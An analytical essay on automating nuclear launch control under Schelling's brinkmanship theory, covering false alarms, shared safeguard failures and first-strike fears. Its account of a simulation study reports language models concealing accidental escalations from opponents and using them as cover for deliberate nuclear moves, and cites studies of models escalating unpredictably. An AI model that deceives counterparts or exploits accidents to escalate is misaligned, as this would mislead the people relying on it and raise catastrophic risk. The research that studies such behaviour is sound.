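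Schwartz and Horowitz note that rivals will be less likely to believe a government's later claims if they catch it bluffing. Rivals can also consider its motives. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim of automation would be more believable from a government that is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own military. Horowitz expects the temptation to automate to be strongest in states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, and suggests North Korea or even Pakistan. Most militaries, though, want to keep control of their nuclear weapons. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said of a planned nuclear bomber that he liked "the man in the loop".

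Rivals can infer from motives which states might automate, but not which have done so. The autocrat's motive also fits badly with Schelling's threat. He would want software because it obeys more reliably than officers do, and that reliability leaves less to chance.

### The owner may not know the odds either

The owner of Schelling's box can state its odds by counting the slots on the wheel, but nobody can list all the ways a complicated program will fail. Horowitz explains that an AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated data, because there is no large collection of real attacks. It might make unpredictable errors in situations the simulations didn't cover.

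*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear actions far out of line with the rest of their play. Rare outliers like these are the hardest failures to quantify. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results.

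To be 95 per cent confident that a system would start a war in fewer than one crisis in a thousand, its owner would have to see it get through about 3,000 independent crises without a failure. There have been only about twenty nuclear crises. Simulations could supply the rest, but the system's failure rate in simulations may differ from its rate in real crises. A real enemy would also be trying to deceive the system, so its failure rate would depend partly on what the enemy did.

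Copies of a program share its faults, which makes the risk even harder to estimate. The earlier figure of 9.5 per cent for the chance that at least one of 100 units fires without authorisation assumed that the units fail independently. If they all run the same program and the fault lies there, the chance of any failure could be as low as the 0.1 per cent for a single unit, but all 100 might then fire together. A rival could know the exact failure rate of a single unit without knowing which of these risks it faced.

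Experience may not make the risk much easier to judge. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), a law journal article, argues that the unpredictability of modern AI lets users of autonomous weapons remain ignorant of the risks to civilians, even after an incident has caused civilian casualties. An owner who wants to keep a useful weapon has little incentive to investigate those risks. Every software update also makes the weapon's past record a poorer guide to its future behavior.

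Schelling never required exact odds, and the danger on the slope he used to illustrate brinkmanship was also uncertain. But the rival and the AI's owner must each be able to judge whether the risk exceeds what they will tolerate, and the owner must also be able to keep it below his own limit.

The two sides may also misjudge an AI system's reliability in different directions. Horowitz suggests that people often trust a new technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and about the right amount only later. This is a conceptual model, and not every technology follows it. If it holds for military AI, the owner and the rival may be at different stages. An unreliable system that both sides trust too much creates a real danger that deters nobody, as the unseen warheads in Cuba did. The owner gets some leverage from a risk that hardly exists when the rival distrusts a reliable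 system.

### Signals that might reveal the risk

A government that wanted its rival to take the danger seriously would have several ways to demonstrate that danger, and the rival would have some ways to find out for itself.

| Signal | What the rival could learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The equipment can carry out a launch | Whether a person approved it, or could have stopped it |
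| Public declaration | The leader has staked his reputation on the claim | Whether the system exists and is switched on |
| Intelligence or a leak | What insiders say about the system | Whether the owner planted the information |
| Exercise | How quickly crews act on the software's advice | Whether they would do the same in a real crisis |
| Past accident | The failure rate is above zero | Whether it was an accident, and whether an update has fixed the fault |

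Demonstrations are poor signals of autonomy. American intelligence mistook the Soviet rehearsal of Perimeter in 1984 for an ordinary test. Militaries also tend to use demonstrations to prove that a weapon works, but a threat that leaves something to chance requires the rival to believe that the weapon might fail. A state that staged a convincing failure would alarm its own allies and generals at least as much as the enemy.

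Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who says publicly that an automated system is active puts his reputation at stake, which may make him more believable. But leaders can easily make such declarations, and these are unlikely to settle how a computer is configured when a president's statement has not settled even whether a large weapon exists. In 2018 President Putin spoke of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, and Horowitz writes that its existence is still disputed.

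Intelligence is probably the best of these signals, because the owner hasn't chosen to send it. Schwartz and Horowitz mention human sources and electronic intercepts. A spy might learn that officers have lost the power to cancel a launch, which matters more than the details of the code. But once a government knows that its rival is listening, it can stage conversations for the rival to overhear.

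They also propose that states publicly threaten sanctions against anyone whom intelligence shows to be building such a system. This would discourage real automation, but it would also give builders a reason to hide it, so a rival would be less likely to learn of a real danger. A state that was only bluffing would avoid the sanctions, because spies would find no system.

### Does doubt about the odds strengthen the threat?

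Schelling's formula gives some support to Schwartz and Horowitz's view that a claim of automation can deter a rival that isn't certain it is true. If a rival thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the system is real, and that a real one would bring a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, the overall risk is 2 per cent. That deters a rival that would lose more than 49 times as much from war as it hopes to gain. If the rival were certain the system was real, it would be deterred if its loss would be more than 9 times its gain.

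Doubt may also add some pressure of its own if leaders dislike a risk they can't calculate, as the British MPs perhaps did.

But a threat tends to weaken over time if the rival is unsure whether the risk is real. Suppose both sides know that one system carries a 5 per cent risk of war each week. The rival thinks a second system is equally likely to be a bluff, carrying no risk, or real, carrying a 10 per cent risk each week. Both systems start with an average weekly risk of 5 per cent. Each quiet week makes the second system look more like a bluff, while the first remains as frightening as before.

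| Quiet weeks so far | Belief that the doubtful system is real | Its perceived risk next week | The known box's risk next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.4% | 5% |

If the system is real, the danger in the thirty-first week is still 10 per cent, about 25 times what the rival believes. The rival's belief is reasonable, since a real system would get through thirty weeks only about 4 per cent of the time. This kind of uncertainty therefore works better in a short crisis than a long one, and it gives a rival that is able to wait a reason to do so.

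If a government is known to bluff, its rival will start with a lower estimate of the risk. Had the rival put the chance that the system was real at one in ten, it would at first have perceived a risk of only 1 per cent a week. Whether doubt helps the threatener thus depends mostly on the rival's first estimate and how soon the rival has to decide.

### Whether giving way makes the rival safer

A rival that believes in the danger must also believe that complying will reduce it. A system might carry a 3 per cent risk of war if the rival defies its owner and none if the rival complies. Calculated as for Schelling's watchdog, this risk deters a rival that would lose more than about 32 times what it hopes to gain. If the system might also mistake an innocent patrol for an attack, so that compliance carries a 2 per cent risk, the loss has to be more than 97 times the gain for deterrence to work.

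The Soviets could have read the instructions on Schelling's box. A simple automatic system could also have instructions, such as to launch if a nuclear weapon explodes in the capital. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast such hard-coded systems, in which they include Dead Hand, with machine-learning programs whose decisions people may not understand. The owner of such a program might not know what would set it off, so his promise that a rival will be safe if it stays away from the border could be wrong.

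Speed causes a similar problem. A summary of a talk by Horowitz, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, singles out faster operations and reduced human control over battlefield choices as the two features of autonomous weapons that matter for deterrence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. If two sets of machines can go from a collision to a battle in minutes, the danger may have done its damage before any leader has had a chance to concede. (Schelling's driver had the same problem with the hitchhiker, but he could choose his speed.)

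The rival also has to tell an accident from an attack. If it complies and then mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack, it will conclude that compliance is useless. When a pilot strays across a border, his government can at least produce the pilot. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to signal that an event was an accident when software is involved. The owner can show a log, but he could have fabricated it.

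Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" that would encourage countries to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. It is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which used notifications and shared information to prevent misunderstandings between navies. He credits that agreement with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. He expects the new one to work best in peacetime, because in a crisis a government using the danger from its machines as a threat would have mixed feelings about explaining them. Even in peacetime, governments may fear that disclosure will help rivals improve their own systems.

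### Accidents in 21 simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models interpret escalation that nobody intended. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

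Any action at the nuclear level, including threats and alerts, had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how high the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. The program told the player responsible that this had been an accident, but the opponent saw only the more severe action.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the games and affected 46 turns. The program prompted players to consider revealing their accidents, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some tried to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "madman" window, because the opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. In another case, it raised the concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance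 to escalate on purpose.

According to Payne, opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 correctly noted that Claude's announcements were unreliable, but attributed this to a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances. Jervis made a similar observation about human leaders.

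If real governments behaved in the same way, an accident could frighten a rival without showing it that the AI's owner had partly lost control, which the rival must understand for Schelling's threat to work. The rival would conclude instead that the owner was determined or treacherous. It might give way to an enemy it thought determined, but it would have less reason to think that a concession would end the danger.

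A model that mistook chance for intent in one game of the simulation could also mistake intent for poor control in another. Once a game had reached the nuclear level, Claude often went further than it had announced, which Payne considers a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2 suggested that such an opponent might be one that "cannot reliably control their own escalation pathway".

### How much the simulation proves

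Payne supports the finding about accidents with quotations but doesn't tally how opponents interpreted the 46 accidents. The design may also have encouraged the error. The program gave each player a list of the times the other had gone far beyond its stated intention, labeled as significant past deceptions. A large accident would apparently have been listed too.

Assuming that an escalation was deliberate is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that in 10 of 100 nuclear-level turns, a player accidentally goes further than it announced. If it also does so on purpose in 30 per cent of the other turns, 27 escalations are deliberate, and the chance that any one of the 37 was an accident is only 27 per cent. If it does so on purpose in only 2 per cent of the other turns, that chance rises to about 85 per cent. A government that usually does what it says can therefore hope to be believed when it calls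 an escalation an accident. Bluffing about automation would damage that reputation.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. An opponent watching its behaviour could not have known that it had intended a limited strike.

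Payne also reports that nuclear threats and attacks rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actual nuclear strikes, the figure is 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent in an appendix. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

This is weak evidence against coercion by risk, because the rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that escalated more gained territory, and the game counted a result as mutual destruction only when both players chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. A player could therefore destroy its opponent and win. According to the instructions, players who backed down would lose their allies, their standing or their regime. Schelling's threat depends on a disaster that both sides would suffer, which the scoring mostly left out.

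Language models may not behave like people. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Human officials might be more willing to consider that an enemy's machine had malfunctioned, or they might also overlook that possibility and react with more anger.

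### How people respond when machines are involved

Most experiments with people have addressed other questions. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames comparing how military players responded to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft. According to a summary in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, players retaliated less aggressively for the drone. This doesn't show how people would react if a machine had killed someone, and the milder response may simply reflect that nobody died.

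*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) comes closer to the question of responsibility. It reports three survey experiments on the American public that varied how much autonomy a weapon had and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. But blaming one's own operator for carelessness is different from deciding whether an enemy government meant to attack.

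A more direct test would present officials with the same incident, such as a drone sinking a patrol boat, but vary whether a pilot, a supervised program or an unsupervised one controlled the drone. The officials would then estimate how likely it was that the enemy intended the attack, and say whether they would expect another if they backed down.

Lin-Greenberg's result also suggests a danger. If governments expect a mild response when they lose a drone, they may send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and the software would then have more opportunities to make a mistake close to a rival's forces.

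## What the risk costs in accidents

A government that loosens control of its nuclear weapons to frighten a rival takes on two kinds of risk. One arises only if the rival misbehaves, for example by attacking a garrison and starting fighting that may spread. The other is always present, for example because a faulty trigger could go off when the rival has done nothing. Only the first kind gives the rival a reason to behave, so the constant risk adds danger without deterring the rival.

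Loosely controlled systems tend to risk setting off a weapon in ordinary times as well as in a crisis, because most of what could set one off in a crisis is already in place beforehand. An officer who can fire without a code can do so at any time, not just during a battle. Crews have to practise with real equipment, and software meant to recognise an attack has to be running before the attack comes. A government could keep its weapons locked and loosen control only in a crisis, but it would be changing its procedures in a hurry, when mistakes are most likely.

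A constant risk adds up over time, like the risk from Schelling's roulette box. The chance of at least one disaster over fifty years is about 5 per cent if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, and about 40 per cent if it is 1 per cent.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the threat achieves. In the earlier example, the threatener's loss from a disaster was 99 times its gain from compliance. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the average annual loss is about a tenth of that gain. To break even, loosening control must, about once every ten years, win compliance that the government would not otherwise have got. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, it must do so every year.

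The risk has probably always varied. The engineer Martin Hellman judges that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total risk of nuclear deterrence failing over sixty-six years, although it made up only 0.13 per cent of that time. That would make it at least 77 times as dangerous as an average month. His estimate is an informed guess, since nobody has measured the risk in any month.

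In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken explains why crises might be so much worse. In peacetime, layers of checks catch almost any single failure. Going on alert removes some of those checks so that the forces can act quickly, just as reports pour into headquarters from all over the world. Each side may also mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. The submarines soon moved away, but in a crisis Soviet officers might have thought the bombers were about to attack.

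In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Bracken called the risk of accidental war minimal in peacetime and considerable in a superpower crisis. If that is right, it helps Schelling's threat, because a rival can avoid most of the danger by not starting a crisis. It would also mean that decades of quiet operation are weak evidence of how the same forces would behave on alert.

### When most alarms would be false

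How far to trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose an automatic trigger detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on any day in peacetime is one in a million. Over a million days, the trigger would go off about once for a real attack and about 100 times when there was none.

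| Situation | Chance of attack per day | Chance of false alarm per day | Share of activations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Crisis, trigger equally reliable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, with more confusing signals | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 67% |

Most activations are false whenever false alarms are more common than detected attacks. Better detection barely helps, since 99 per cent of peacetime activations would be false even if the trigger never missed an attack. Switching the trigger on only in a crisis helps a great deal, unless the crisis also produces many more false alarms, which it probably would if Bracken is right about alerts.

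Real warning systems have given false alarms far more often than this imaginary one. Bracken reports that American commands safely handled some 1,500 from 1979 through 1982, about one a day. In 1979 an operator's mistake sent out a message that the country was under attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and missile and submarine bases automatically went on higher alert. A 46-cent computer chip caused the 1980 false alarm that nearly reached President Carter. Crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers for take-off, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

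None of these alarms could launch a missile without people reviewing it first. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up. Chatham House argues that individuals have prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. An automatic launch system would have no officer to make that decision. But a government can't count on the next officer to disobey at the right moment, and an officer who disobeyed during a real attack would defeat the purpose of the system.

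### Why safeguards can fail together

One way to reduce false alarms is to require two triggers to agree. Suppose that in peacetime a real attack occurs on one day in a million, and each trigger gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the false alarms are independent, both triggers will be wrong on the same day only once in 100 million days, and about 99 per cent of joint activations will be real. But if one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both triggers, they will be wrong together about once in a million days, and about half of joint activations will be false.

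Shared causes of this sort are easy to overlook. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a false alarm sent American bomber crews rushing to the runways. The bomber headquarters had lost contact with its warning stations. Its supposedly separate lines to them all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system if its parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next with little time to intervene. Adding a safeguard to such a system also adds parts, which can fail or interact with the others in new ways. Operators who trust the safeguard may also take more risks.

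The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this view on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with a more optimistic theory, which holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they put safety first, build in redundancy and learn from their mistakes. Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the history of these forces, even though they had never caused an accidental war and so seemed to support the optimistic theory.

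Two false warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they took off. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Someone was running a training tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. The alarm system and the training tape were both meant to make the forces safer or more reliable, but each helped to produce a false warning.

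Unrelated errors can look connected. Bracken describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when four reports reached American commanders: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. A program that took four simultaneous signs as strong evidence of an attack could have wrongly concluded that one was under way, as a worried officer could have.

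Sagan's cases show how safeguards fail, but they are weak evidence of how often all the safeguards would fail and let a war start. An optimist can reply that something stopped every incident, as safeguards are meant to. But nobody knows how many more failures it would have taken to start a war, or whether the remaining checks would have failed together.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The American Patriot air defence system has used supervised automation in combat. Its software can identify and engage targets while an operator watches and can intervene. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for an Iraqi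 ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

These mistakes are consistent with a low error rate, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of the eleven engagements therefore destroyed a friendly aircraft, even though the software must have classified the vast majority of friendly flights correctly. Operators could veto an engagement, but they had little time to do so, and the panel found that the Army had trained them to trust the software.

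That error rate is not a valid estimate for nuclear weapons. A Patriot crew expects to fire often and may die if it hesitates, whereas a president with submarines at sea has time to wait. Nuclear orders also pass through more people. On the other hand, the Army could learn from many tests and an earlier war, and no country has such experience with a nuclear launch system. The Patriot cases show how supervision can become a formality when a person has one minute to decide and a machine presents its conclusion as certain, but they don't show how often that would happen in a nuclear command post.

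In the same war, a friendly Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. He had reason to think the battery might be about to shoot him down.

### How loose control can invite a first strike

The pilot's reasoning is an example of what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Loosened control can put two nuclear powers in this position, since each must consider that the other's weapons may go off without anyone deciding on war.

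In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling works out when this fear would make a calculating government attack. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war in which both attack at once is worth 0. Attacking first is worth h, and being attacked first is worth −h. Let p be the chance that the rival will attack although it shouldn't, through a mistake, madness or disobedience. A government that waits gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −h with probability p. If it attacks, it gets h unless the rival is attacking too. Waiting is better if

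(1 − p) − ph > (1 − p)h, or p < 1 − h.

When h is 0.5, a government should wait unless it thinks the rival is more likely than not to attack. When a first strike would disarm the rival so thoroughly that h is 0.95, a 5 per cent chance that the rival will attack is enough to make the government attack first. Loosening control raises p directly, so a government that does it to make its rival more cautious may instead push the rival over the threshold for attacking.

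In this model, the two sides' fears do not reinforce each other, although Schelling had expected them to, with each side worrying about what the other thought it was thinking. If p is below the threshold for both sides, neither attacks out of fear, and both know it. If p is above the threshold for one side, that side attacks, and the other expects this and attacks as well. A little more loosening may therefore have no effect, or it may start a war.

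The spiral does appear once each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A government that feels more threatened can require less evidence before it launches. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival is then in more danger and has a reason to require less evidence too.

Suppose one side loosens control and adds 2 percentage points to the chance that it will attack by mistake. Suppose also that each side answers every extra point of danger from the other by accepting half a point more of false-alarm risk itself. By the time both have finished adjusting, the original 2 points have grown to 4, about 2.7 from the side that loosened control and 1.3 from its rival. If each side answered with 0.9 of a point, the total would be 20. (These are invented figures, and the simple sum works only while the risks are fairly small.)

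Both governments would be better off if they agreed to demand more evidence. But neither could easily check that the other was keeping the agreement, because it concerns how officers will interpret an ambiguous report. Schelling suggested that a rich country might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, much as a businessman who doesn't quite trust his partner might buy him a padlock so that neither could open their vault alone.

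A rise in p matters less to countries with well-protected forces, because such forces lower h. The fear is strongest where a first strike might succeed, and Horowitz expects the temptation to automate to be strongest there too. The states most tempted to loosen control may therefore be the ones whose rivals would have the most reason to attack early.

### Whether the fear of accidents coerces

The British surveys measured how dangerous people think automation is. In the first, Schwartz and Horowitz asked respondents how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO did not cross Putin's line. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance more than 13 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary one.

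Members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith that a government would test such a system thoroughly before using it, and infer that leaders may be somewhat less hesitant to adopt automation than some people believe. But most of the eighty-five experts in a survey they cite thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation, so it would be hasty to conclude that the politicians are better informed. With only 117 MPs, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

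Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may help the state making the threat, since a target that expects a malfunction may back down to avoid it.

Their own figures raise a difficulty for this. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it didn't. Crossing the line therefore added no more danger under the automated threat than under the ordinary one, so by Schelling's arithmetic the automated threat should have been no better a deterrent. Yet respondents were less willing to cross the line under it. Perhaps they judged each danger separately, or became more cautious at any increase in nuclear danger. They may also have assumed that Putin would turn the system off if NATO held back, although they weren't told he would.

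Fear of accidents works much better for a compellent demand than for a standing deterrent threat. If the demand is for a withdrawal, for example, the target can end the risk by withdrawing, because the owner will then switch the system off. Under a standing deterrent threat the system stays on, so the target still faces the risk of an accident even if it complies.

### Is some chance of accidental war worth keeping?

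Schelling's theory supports a case for answering no to the question in Bracken's (1988) title, *Do we really want to eliminate the chance of accidental war?* Arms Control Wonk calls the potential for loss of control "a feature" rather than a bug. If accidental war were impossible, a rival could provoke any crisis it liked, knowing that only a deliberate decision could lead to nuclear war, and the defender would again have to threaten something nobody believed it would do. Schelling thought the danger of accidental war might already be restraining the Soviet Union, which could see that American forces went on alert whenever it caused trouble, whether or not Washington meant the alert as a threat.

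Some strategists think governments already worry too much about accidents. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) hold that accidents don't cause wars, and that unless Taiwan and the United States understand this clearly, they are liable to act so tentatively that they signal weakness to China. If they are right, accidents do little harm. But a rival that agreed with them would have no reason to fear a clash getting out of hand, so a threat based on that fear would do little to deter it.

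Schelling himself says in *The Strategy of Conflict* that one generally wants to minimize the likelihood of accidental war, and that this seems particularly important when forces are on alert. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he discusses several ways rivals could do this together. After an accident, a government could tell the other side what had happened and ask it to take no action until the situation was clear. Observers might verify that neither side was preparing an attack, but they might also help an enemy find the weapons it would need to destroy. The two sides could plan beforehand how to come down from high alert at the same pace, since whichever relaxed first would be exposed.

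These measures can also strengthen the threat. Suppose defiance carries a 2 per cent risk of war, and compliance still carries a 1 per cent risk because neither side dares to relax its alert. By the same calculation as for Schelling's watchdog, the threat deters a rival that would lose more than 98 times as much in a war as it hopes to gain by defiance. If a plan for standing down together cuts the risk after compliance to 0.1 per cent, the loss needs to be only about 52 times the gain. The plan makes the world safer and also strengthens the threat, because complying now gives the rival more safety.

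Other precautions do reduce leverage, such as requiring an extra person to approve a launch or building forces that can survive an attack. Schelling nevertheless argued for forces that could survive and wait. His argument makes sense if even a small constant risk must bring victory in a major dispute every decade to be worth running, and if it may also tempt a frightened rival to strike first.

He also doubted that anyone could remove the risk entirely. Below some level, he wrote, a government can make a false alarm less likely only by accepting greater dangers, such as failing to respond to a real attack. A rival considering a crisis would therefore face some risk even from a government that had taken every sensible precaution, though neither side could say how large the risk was.
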